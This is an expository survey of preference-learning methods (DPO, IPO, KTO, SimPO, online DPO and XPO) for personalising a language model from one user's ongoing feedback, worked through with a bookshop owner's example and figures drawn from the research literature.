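# Online and continual preference learning for personalised language models

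## What it means to personalise a model from a stream of feedback

Personalising a language model means fitting its responses to one person. Developers usually train a chat model on the preferences of many people through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators judge responses and the model learns to produce the kind they favour. This assumes that everybody shares roughly one set of values. Cao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *COPE*, argue that the resulting model reflects the group's average preferences and may underrepresent those of minorities. A personalised model has to learn where one user departs from that average. The evidence comes in small amounts over months of ordinary use, during which the user's preferences may change.

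Suppose Ana runs a bookshop and has an assistant draft her reviews, customer emails and newsletter. From January, she gives some drafts a thumbs up or down, rewrites others before sending them, and occasionally tells the assistant what it got wrong. She likes short, chatty copy. In July she begins selling to libraries, and from then on she wants her emails to be detailed and formal. She doesn't want exclamation marks at any point in the year.

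### The model and the places where learning can go

The prompt x is what Ana types plus anything the application adds to it, and the response y is the draft that comes back. The model picks its words partly at random, so it is in effect a probability distribution π(y | x) over the many possible responses to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "policy" and "language model" interchangeably. Personalisation shifts probability towards the responses Ana would like.

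Suppose the assistant offers her two openings for the newsletter and she picks the shorter one. Her choice yields a preference pair, meaning two responses to one prompt, one chosen and the other rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the policy on such pairs without first fitting a separate model of the user's approval. DPO also penalises the policy for departing from a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model.

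A system can keep what it learns about Ana in the model's weights (parametric storage) or in records that it looks up when needed (non-parametric storage). Training a full set of weights for every user would cost far too much. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, put a single copy of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, at 350 GB. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

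W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is a small number. B starts at zero, so a new adapter leaves the model exactly as it was. Training then changes only the r(d + k) entries of B and A. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4096 as an example of a matrix dimension and uses a rank of 8. For a square matrix of that size the adapter has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 parameters, against 16,777,216 in the matrix itself, or one for every 256. A LoRA adapter for Ana would consist of all the small matrices that her feedback has shaped, and the system would load them when she logs in. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 need about 354 GB of storage, where a hundred full copies would need 35 TB.

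Retrieval does not change the model's weights. The system searches Ana's past interactions for those relevant to the current request and adds them to the prompt, so a request for an email to a library brings up the last library emails she corrected. These examples take up room in the prompt, and a bad match can mislead the model. Because a year of drafts is a lot of text, some systems keep only a replay buffer, a limited store of past interactions for later training or retrieval. *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) keeps at most 50 interactions per user in its buffer and puts no more than two of them into a prompt.

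### Online, continual and personalised

A method can be online without being continual, and continual without being personalised.

"Online" describes where the responses in the training data come from. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training with everything else held equal, including the loss and the use of prompts from a fixed dataset. Offline training also took its responses from a fixed dataset, while online training sampled them from the current policy, which makes them on-policy data. Guo and colleagues' method is online in this sense, because the policy generates two responses, a second language model picks the better one, and the policy is trained on the result. However, the prompts come from a fixed set, and the second model's choices approximate the preferences of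 human annotators in general, so no individual user gives feedback. Many methods called online are only partially online, because they collect their data in batches after each update of the model (*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, 2026).

A continual learner trains on new data, such as Ana's July emails, as it arrives, without retraining on all the earlier data. Kim and Kim's system is continual and personalised but not online, because its adapters learn from texts users wrote and never from responses the model sampled.

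"Personalised" concerns whose preferences the data express. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) observe that a model can learn one user's preferences from that user's edits, or general preferences from many users' edits. Cao and colleagues' system is online, continual and personalised. It gives each user an embedding, a short series of learned vectors placed before the prompt, and updates both the embeddings and the shared model after every session. Ana needs a method that is continual and personalised, but whether it should also be online is disputed.

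### The formal problem

Kim and Kim divide time into periods t = 1 to T, following an initial history at t = 0. In each period a new batch of the user's interactions, D(t), becomes available, and the system has to turn the old user state into a new one:

S(t) = update(S(t−1), D(t))

In their system, the state S consists of an adapter and a replay buffer. In other systems, it may be an embedding or a page of notes. Ana's year has T = 12 monthly periods. A response in any month may use only evidence from before the request. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) adds the practical condition that the resources needed to take in a fixed amount of new data should not grow with the length of the history.

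The system has no direct access to the user's preferences. Cao and colleagues give each simulated user a preference profile that the assistant cannot read, and let the user comment on a response with probability p, set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) likewise assumes that a hidden preference lies behind every edit, and that an assistant that inferred it correctly would minimise the user's edits.

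Each update has two competing aims. *RAIE* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, calls them plasticity (acquiring new knowledge) and stability (retaining old knowledge). In July the assistant must pick up Ana's new formality and still leave out exclamation marks. If the same weights encode both habits, training on one can damage the other. In the severe case, called catastrophic forgetting, later training causes a large loss of earlier learned behaviour. The usual remedies either limit changes to important weights or replay old examples.

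Retaining everything would also be a mistake, because Ana no longer wants chatty emails. Xie and colleagues therefore score film-genre preferences separately according to whether the latest data restate them, reverse them or do not mention them. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) also distinguishes replacing a preference from adding one. In one experiment, a simulated user's preference flips to its opposite after 250 interactions. In another, three compatible preferences are introduced one after another, for 500 interactions each, and the model learns the later ones while keeping the earlier ones. Ana's change is less clear-cut than either, because it applies to her emails but perhaps not to her newsletter.

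There is some evidence that real users change over time. Kim and Kim studied abstracts by 100 researchers and product reviews by 100 customers, dividing each person's history into five consecutive periods. On every measure, including vocabulary and style, the distance between a user's first and last periods exceeded the random variation within that user's writing, by a factor of 1.86 to 7.13 for abstracts and 2.22 to 4.33 for reviews. Kim and Kim rightly do not treat every such difference as a change in preference, since a chemist who moves to a new topic will write different abstracts even if their preferences stay the same. Preference drift, in the strict sense, is a lasting change in what the user wants.

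### What users leave behind

Ana's feedback takes several forms, and only some of them contain a preference pair.

| Form of feedback | What Ana does | Does it contain a preference pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks one of two drafts | Yes |
| Thumb up or down | Rates a single draft | No, only the chosen or the rejected half |
| Edit | Rewrites a draft before sending it | Yes, her version over the original |
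| Follow-up message | Complains, corrects or asks again | Usually only the rejected half |
| Her own text | Writes a review without help | No, it is a model to imitate, with nothing rejected |

Comparisons fit DPO best, but they interrupt the user's work. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1 to 3% of users give explicit feedback such as rankings and thumbs, and that those who do often hold extreme opinions. Cao and colleagues' lowest setting, a comment on a quarter of all interactions, seems high by comparison. Feedback inside the conversation is more common, occurring in about 30% of conversations according to an earlier finding that Wang and colleagues cite.

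An edit carries more information than a rating. Misra and colleagues get three signals from it: a preference pair, a target text for the model to imitate, and a cost, which they measure by how much of the draft the user changed. These signals can conflict. If Ana is in a hurry and repairs only the worst sentence, her version is better than the draft but still a poor text to imitate, so the preference pair is safer to learn from. If she sends a draft unchanged, the cost is zero and there is no preference pair.

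Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, sort users' follow-up messages into five kinds: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out a fault and correcting it, pointing out a fault without correcting it, asking for clarification, and expressing satisfaction. In one example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. That correction is good evidence of this user's tastes, but not of what other people want from a pasta recipe. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model screen the negative messages for points that would apply to anyone asking the same question, and set aside all but the 47.9% that passed. Some of the messages they set aside presumably contain nothing to act on, but a system personalised to one user should look there for that user's tastes.

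A complaint identifies a bad response without supplying a good one. In the collection of 88,920 conversations that Wang and colleagues used, about 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction, but only 491 had an unsatisfactory response followed by a satisfactory one, which gives a pair directly. For the other complaints, they use the disliked response as the rejected half and sample a new one from the current policy as the chosen half. This produces plenty of pairs, but it assumes that the new response is better, which no user has confirmed. A developer can also start with a good response, using a text that Ana wrote as the chosen half and a model's attempt at the same task as the rejected half.

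Many experiments also use the user's own texts as reference answers, usually scoring the model's output against them with ROUGE. ROUGE measures word overlap between the generated text and the user's text on a scale from 0 to 1. ROUGE-1 counts the single words they share, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both. A high score means the model's wording is close to the user's, which is only indirect evidence that the user would have liked the output. For scale, the small model that Kim and Kim started from scored about 0.30 on ROUGE-1 before any personalisation.

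### Five views and what divides them

Researchers have proposed five ways of keeping a model fitted to someone like Ana.

- Train on fresh comparisons, so that the model learns from responses it would give now and not from those of an earlier or different model.
- Treat old and new preferences differently, because a rating from January may no longer hold in August.
- Give each user a small set of separate weights, so that Ana's tastes do not blend with everyone else's.
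- Store preferences as text and leave the weights alone, since the system can revise a written note without any training.
- Update the weights only on interactions that seem to carry a new and lasting preference, and retrieve the rest when a request calls for it.

Some of these can be combined, and the disagreement among their supporters rests on three questions of fact. The first is whether user feedback is safe to train on. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the content of feedback from real chat logs improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that such feedback does help models fix their mistakes, and that automated judges often fail to recognise the corrected response. The second is whether repeated updates cause forgetting, so that by December Ana's adapter has lost what it learned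 in March. The third is whether changing the weights adds anything to retrieval. If a few well-chosen examples in the prompt produce equally good drafts, there is little reason to train on Ana's feedback, and forgetting in the weights is no longer a problem.

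## How direct preference optimisation turns one comparison into a weight update

When Ana picks the shorter of two newsletter openings, her choice shows which one she prefers, but not how good either is. Training on that choice requires a rule for converting it into a change in the model's weights. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO rule from the objective already used in RLHF, and the derivation also shows where the rule can go wrong.

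### From a choice to a loss

The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a numerical reward r(x, y), which here stands for how much Ana likes it. The probability that she picks y₁ over y₂ is then

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and an advantage of 2 gives 0.88. Because only the difference counts, Ana's choices cannot reveal whether both drafts were excellent or both were poor.

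RLHF estimates r from a collection of comparisons and then searches for the policy π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of the natural logarithm of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference model. The constant β controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could produce responses for which the reward estimate is unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

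This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose only two openings were possible, both equally likely under the reference model, and the short one had a reward 0.2 higher. The best policy would write the short opening 88% of the time with β = 0.1, but only 55% of the time with β = 1.

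A real model has far too many possible responses for anyone to add up Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues get round this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. What remains is the log-ratio of each response,

ρ(y) = log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]

which measures how much likelier the response is under the policy than under the reference model. A log-ratio of +2 means about 7.4 times as likely, and −1 means about 0.37 times as likely. Putting log-ratios into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of Ana's choice in terms of the two models alone, and DPO trains the policy to make that probability high. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss to minimise is

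DPO: L = −log σ(β[ρ(y⁺) − ρ(y⁻)])

The policy replaces the reward model, since β times the log-ratio serves as the reward. The derivation treats π₀ as fixed, but *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) resets it at the start of each training stage.

### One update in numbers

Call the quantity inside σ the margin, m = β[ρ(y⁺) − ρ(y⁻)]. One step of gradient descent on one pair changes the trainable weights θ by

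Δθ = η × β × σ(−m) × [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

For Ana, θ would be the entries of her LoRA adapter. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases the quantity that follows it. The bracket therefore pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same step for a single label from a single user, with both responses freshly sampled.

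The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the current log-ratios assign to the wrong choice. The table gives its value for one pair in four situations, with β = 0.1.

| Situation | ρ(y⁺) | ρ(y⁻) | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Partly learned | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.43 |
| Wrong way round | −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 0.854 | 0.57 |
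| Both less likely | −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.43 |

Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the formula gives Ana's choice a probability of one half. After some updates, the short opening is 7.4 times as likely as it was and the long one 0.37 times as likely, so their log-ratios are 2 and −1. The difference of 3, multiplied by 0.1, gives a margin of 0.3. The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.554, and the factor that scales the pair's update has fallen by about 15%, from 0.5 to 0.43. A pair that the model still ranks the wrong way round by the same margin gets a larger factor, 0.57. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

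The weight shrinks slowly. At β = 0.1, it falls to 0.1 only when the difference between the log-ratios reaches about 22. It never reaches zero, so Ana's single choice keeps increasing that difference for as long as training continues.

### Variants for one person's feedback

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) addresses that endless pull. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers a response that beats another every time. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this certainty only with an infinite difference in reward, so the best DPO policy gives the loser a probability of zero, however large β is. The penalty for leaving the reference model then has no effect. Small samples can produce the same result even when the true preference is uncertain. If Ana prefers short openings 80% of the time and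 compares the same two openings three times, she will choose the short one all three times about half the time. In practice she sees most pairs only once, so nearly every preference in her data looks certain.

IPO replaces the endless pull with a target:

IPO: L = (ρ(y⁺) − ρ(y⁻) − 1/(2τ))²

The constant τ does the same job as β. With τ = 0.1 the target difference is 5, so the difference for the partly learned pair in the table would grow from 3 to 5 and then stop, and a difference that overshot 5 would shrink back. If two responses start out equally likely and one always wins, IPO raises the winner's probability to 0.62 when τ = 1, whereas DPO raises it to 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this difference on toy problems with three possible actions. At every regularisation strength they tried, DPO raised the probability of the action that won all its comparisons to 1, and IPO did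 not. They did not test this on language models.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single thumbs, which DPO cannot use. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, compare each rated response with a general baseline, z₀, instead of with a rejected partner:

KTO: L = λ₊[1 − σ(β(ρ(y) − z₀))] for a thumbs up, or λ₋[1 − σ(β(z₀ − ρ(y)))] for a thumbs down

The baseline estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall. To save compute, the system matches each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. One thumbs-up or thumbs-down is therefore not enough for a standard update, which needs a batch of at least two examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend between 8 and 128, which an occasional rater like Ana could take weeks to provide.

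The weights λ₊ and λ₋ correct for people who complain more than they praise. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing them so that the total weight on good examples is 1 to 1.5 times the total on bad ones. In the chat logs that Wang and colleagues used, with 5% satisfaction and 12% dissatisfaction, that would mean weighting each expression of satisfaction 2.4 to 3.6 times as heavily as each expression of dissatisfaction. KTO can cope with much greater imbalance. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still did better than its DPO counterpart after the experimenters discarded 90% of the good examples. In a stricter test on another model, they removed all pairs by keeping only one response per prompt. KTO's outputs then beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for DPO trained on the full pairs. The error margins overlap, so we can safely conclude only that KTO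 lost little by doing without pairs.

KTO and DPO also treat surprising feedback in opposite ways. DPO gives the most weight to the pairs the model misranks most badly, with a weight of 0.98 at a margin of −4. In KTO the corresponding factor peaks at 0.25 near the baseline and drops to about 0.02 for a liked response equally far on the wrong side. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against mislabelled examples, at the risk of ignoring correct ones that are hard to learn. For a user whose preferences change, that risk is serious. If Ana's adapter has spent six months making formal emails unlikely, KTO would give her first thumbs up for a formal email in July as little weight as a mistaken click. DPO would give it a large weight immediately, even if she had clicked by mistake.

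Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, object that DPO needs a second model during training and rewards something other than what the policy uses when it writes. DPO can increase the chosen response's lead over the reference model and still leave the rejected response more probable. Among their training pairs, a DPO-trained model gave the chosen response the higher average log-probability per word (strictly per token, a word or piece of a word) only about half the time. SimPO uses that average as the reward:

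SimPO: L = −log σ((β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x) − γ)

where |y| is the number of tokens in y and γ is a lead that the chosen response has to reach. Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers the total probability of a text. A 20-token draft with a log-probability of −30 beats a 100-token draft with −120 on the total, but loses on the average, at −1.5 against −1.2. When Meng and colleagues took the division out, the model drifted towards long, poor responses.

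On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which a strong model judges the answers, SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 percentage points. IPO did worse than DPO in the same tests, with 11.8% against 15.1% on one version of the Mistral model and 20.3% against 26.8% on another. These experiments used large general datasets, so they are weak evidence of how the methods compare on a few dozen choices by one person, the case where IPO's target should help most.

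SimPO's advantages also shrink for a single user. When Ana's weights are a LoRA adapter, the reference model can be the same network with the adapter switched off, so dropping the reference model saves computation but hardly any memory. Without the penalty, something else has to stop the policy from drifting. Meng and colleagues credit a small learning rate, the general robustness of language models, and training data that cover many domains and tasks, but Ana's data cover only a bookshop.

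If the user actually compares pairs of responses, DPO with few passes over the data, or IPO, seems a better starting point than KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better than KTO when the preferences contain little noise and few contradictions, and one person probably contradicts herself less than a crowd does, at least until her tastes change. If the user gives thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings instead, KTO is the natural choice.

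### When the chosen response becomes less likely

In the last row of the table, both responses have lost probability. The chosen opening is 0.37 times as likely as before training, yet the margin, loss and gradient weight are the same as in the second row, where it became 7.4 times as likely. DPO controls only the difference between the log-ratios. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which Ana never judged. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

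The chosen response's probability often falls during training. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a run in which it rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected response's probability fell throughout. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), both probabilities fell in Pythia-410M, a small open model, as probability shifted to outputs the model was already confident about. The logarithm is part of the cause. If a response has a probability of 0.01, raising it by 0.009 adds 0.64 to its log-probability, but lowering it by 0.009 subtracts 2.3. Lowering the rejected response's probability therefore reduces the loss more than raising the chosen one's by the same amount. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also points out that driving the rejected probability to zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever happens to the chosen response.

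Razin and colleagues showed that DPO can move probability from the preferred answer to one with the opposite meaning. They trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers, which removes most of the complications that earlier researchers had blamed for the preferred answer losing probability. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. This happens because a DPO step moves the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors that represent the chosen and rejected words. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so most of what makes them negative cancels out, and the remaining direction may favour an unrelated or even opposite word.

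For longer responses they measure similarity with a score,

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

where H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the internal vectors that the model computes along the chosen and rejected texts, and ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ is their inner product. Higher scores mean more similar pairs and more displacement. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some responses to unsafe requests over others, with refusals as the preferred ones, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Leaving out the pairs with the highest scores prevented this, and worked better than adding a term to the loss that rewards the chosen text directly. Replacing DPO with IPO did not cure displacement in the one-word experiments.

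This is awkward for learning from edits. When Ana deletes one exclamation mark and sends the email, the chosen and rejected texts are almost the same, and such pairs are likely to score high. Yet a personal assistant should learn from her correction. Discarding every light edit would be too crude, because Razin and colleagues found that overlap in wording does not identify the harmful pairs. To find them, a developer would have to compute the score with the model in use. Some displacement is also harmless, such as when the probability moves from Ana's chosen opening to others that are just as short and chatty.

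Repeated training on the same pairs can make chosen responses even less likely and lower the quality of the output. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries and tracked the probability of each chosen summary through four passes over the data. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became less likely still in every later pass. A GPT-4 judge preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. A system that trains every week on the same small buffer of one user's pairs could make four passes within a month.

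Pipano and colleagues trace the fall to DPO's derivation. The DPO loss can also be derived from a different problem, which penalises departures from the reference model only for responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as any in it, the best policy for that problem gives every response in the dataset, chosen or rejected, at most 1/e (about 0.37) of its reference probability. Pipano and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with one whose minimum lies at the reference probability, which strengthens the pull back towards the reference model as a chosen response's probability falls. Only 4.21% of the summaries whose probability fell in the first pass then continued to fall, and the win rate stayed close to 51% through all four passes. Their method prevented the damage but produced almost no improvement over the original model. The win rates come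 from one model and one dataset, with β at 0.01, a much weaker penalty than in the worked example. A developer can watch for the problem by logging the chosen response's probability separately, since the fall cannot be seen in the loss.

### What a fixed set of pairs leaves out

Displacement does more harm because the data contain no comparisons involving the responses that gain probability. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) concludes that a DPO step should make a response more likely when its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance implied by the current policy. The data provide no such signal for a response that never appears in them. Its probability can still change, because all the probabilities must add up to 1 and the same weights determine every response's probability, but none of Ana's judgements guides that change.

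The gap widens as the policy changes. In January, Ana's pairs set chatty drafts against long-winded ones. By September, if training has worked, the assistant writes formal emails to libraries, and she needs it to offer a choice between two formal emails, one perhaps too stiff. None of the January pairs helps with that choice, and training on them again would only reinforce distinctions the model has already learned. Her edits have a related problem from the start. The DPO recipe assumes that both responses came from the reference model, but the model may almost never produce an email like one she rewrote herself. For datasets from another source, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model to imitate the chosen responses, which narrows the mismatch but adds a training stage.

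*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* shows that, with a fixed sampling policy, the error shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of pairs and C measures how poorly the sampled responses cover those that the best policy would give. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs, and poor coverage raises the number further. A company with a million comparisons has enough data for this, but a user who makes one comparison a week has only about fifty pairs after a year.

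The obvious remedy is to collect pairs from the current policy, but *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that fully online methods need frequent access to a judge during training. The paper also describes a less demanding compromise: generate a batch of new responses before training starts or resumes, have them judged, and mix the resulting pairs with the older data. For a personal assistant, the best judge is the user, who has limited time to compare responses.

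## The case for training on fresh comparisons

Online DPO fills the gaps in a fixed set of pairs by repeatedly having the current model write both responses, getting a judgement on them and updating the model. The best argument for this loop is that it corrects its own errors. Suppose an update on Ana's short newsletter openings also makes short but rude openings more likely. A fixed dataset with no rude openings gives no signal against them. In the loop, a rude opening eventually appears in a pair, and the more likely such openings have become, the sooner this happens. Ana then rejects it, and the next update makes it less likely.

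### The loop and its batched version

In the form that Guo and colleagues gave it in 2024, each round has four steps:

1. Take a prompt x and sample two responses from the current policy π(t).
2. Ask the judge which is better, and label that one y⁺ and the other y⁻.
3. Take one DPO step on the pair, which turns π(t) into π(t+1).
4. Return to step 1 with π(t+1).

The reference model stays fixed throughout. The policy's weights determine which responses it samples and how probable each one is, but the update ignores their effect on sampling and treats the two responses as given texts. Step 3 is therefore the same as in offline DPO, and IPO or another pairwise loss can replace the DPO loss. Because the current policy generates both responses, the pairs match the model from the start and continue to match it as it changes.

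*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello et al., 2024) showed that training with the IPO loss on fresh pairs amounts to self-play, in which the policy competes against itself and a judge picks the winner. The process aims for a Nash equilibrium, roughly a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy can exist even if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that Bradley–Terry rewards cannot represent. The paper's variant, IPO-MD, samples from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model.

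Iterated DPO runs the same loop in large batches. The developer samples thousands of pairs from one version of the model, has them all judged, trains on them and only then samples again. This is easier to organise, because many machines can generate and judge responses at the same time.

Between batches, the developer can also reset the reference model to the latest policy. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each round, but no longer limits its total departure from the original model. For a reference policy π₀ and a reward r, the best policy is proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β). If that policy becomes the new reference and the reward stays the same, the next round multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds the result is π₀ × exp(kr/β), up to scaling, which is the best policy for a weaker penalty of β/k. In the earlier example of two equally likely openings with rewards 0.2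 apart, one round at β = 1 raised the better opening to 55%, but twelve monthly rounds with resets would raise it to 92%.

### Offline and online training compared

Guo and colleagues had human raters compare models trained with offline and online DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, the raters preferred the online model 63.7% of the time and the offline model 7.7%, and called the rest ties. The figures were 58.6% against 20.2% for helpfulness and 60.3% against 3.8% for harmlessness. Offline DPO also overfitted, and its win rate over the starting model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising.

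These margins do not isolate the effect of fresh responses, because the labels also came from different judges. Offline DPO learned from human labels, while online DPO learned from labels produced by a large language model, PaLM 2-L. A poor judge can evidently cancel the benefit of fresh responses, since online DPO won 82.1% of its comparisons with offline DPO when PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, but only 35.8% when the much smaller PaLM 2-XS did. Gemini Pro scored the comparisons in both cases.

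*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem in a later experiment. It used the same judge for every version, and even the offline pairs came from the model about to be trained, so only the age of the responses varied. This age depended on the number of training steps between refreshes, when the model generating the responses was updated to the latest weights. A program checked the answers to maths problems, and a reward model scored the responses to chat prompts.

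| Training | Steps between refreshes | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | – | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | No refresh | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | Unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 58.5% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 62.8% |

The standard errors are between 1 and 2 percentage points. Fresh responses made a large difference, particularly in chat, but refreshing them at every step was hardly better than refreshing them every ten steps. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that learns from a group of scored responses, did about as well as online DPO, at 58.1% compared with 59.1% for online DPO.

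In the chat experiment, 32 steps covered all 1,000 prompts, so ten steps used about 310 pairs. Ana, who makes one comparison a week, would take six years to produce that many. A system that gathered her choices for a month before updating should lose little, provided the monthly update moves the model no further than ten steps did in the experiment.

Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2025) found smaller gains in *Voxtral*, a report on two speech models from Mistral. Switching from offline to online DPO raised the quality grade of answers about audio recordings from 3.92 to 4.08 out of 5 for the smaller model and from 4.19 to 4.38 for the larger one. But the larger model became slightly worse at transcribing short English recordings, with a word error rate of 6.50% instead of 6.32%. Mistral released the smaller model with online DPO and the larger one without it.

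Other abilities can suffer more. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on chat, accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. The chat responses also grew longer, because the reward model scored longer ones higher. In the maths experiments, responses were more likely to collapse to very short ones if the reference model stayed fixed. This is a reason to reset it, even though doing so weakens the penalty.

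### Better answers that the model never samples

Fresh sampling also has a weakness, because Ana can choose a formal email only if her assistant drafts one. By July, six months of choosing chatty drafts might leave the assistant writing a formal email only once in a thousand drafts. If she then compares two drafts each week, she sees 104 in a year, and there is about a 10% chance that even one is formal.

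Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail badly. Their example has only two possible responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference model that makes the better response so rare that, with a probability that does not shrink with β, online DPO stays well short of the best policy for the first

½ × exp(1/(8β))

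rounds. That is 6 rounds at β = 0.05, 259 at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. At Ana's pace, 259 rounds would take five years. This is a worst case, but it shows that on-policy data alone does not guarantee progress.

Their method, XPO, makes two changes to online DPO. Only one response in each pair comes from the current policy, and the other, ỹ, comes from the reference model. The loss also gains an extra term:

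XPO: L = (sum of the DPO losses on all pairs so far) + α × (sum of log π(ỹ | x) over the responses drawn from the reference model)

Minimising the extra term makes the reference model's typical responses less likely. Since probabilities add up to 1, other responses become more likely, including some that nobody has judged yet. The constant α sets the strength of this effect.

Xie and colleagues describe the term as optimism. In the DPO derivation, a response's reward is β times its log-ratio plus β log Z(x), and β log Z(x) is also the highest value the training objective can reach for that prompt. If a familiar response has a known reward, a lower π(y | x) implies a higher β log Z(x). A policy that makes familiar responses less likely is therefore acting as if better ones were available. The model improves if they are; otherwise, the judge rejects the new responses and the DPO losses move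 the policy back toward the familiar ones.

Under certain assumptions, the number of comparisons XPO needs to come within ε of the best policy grows roughly as C × log|Π|/ε², where |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent and C measures how hard it is for any single sampling distribution to cover all their responses. Unlike the figure for online DPO, this one does not grow exponentially as β shrinks, though its constants grow exponentially with the range of possible rewards. The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the model can represent the best policy, and that log-ratios stay within a fixed bound.

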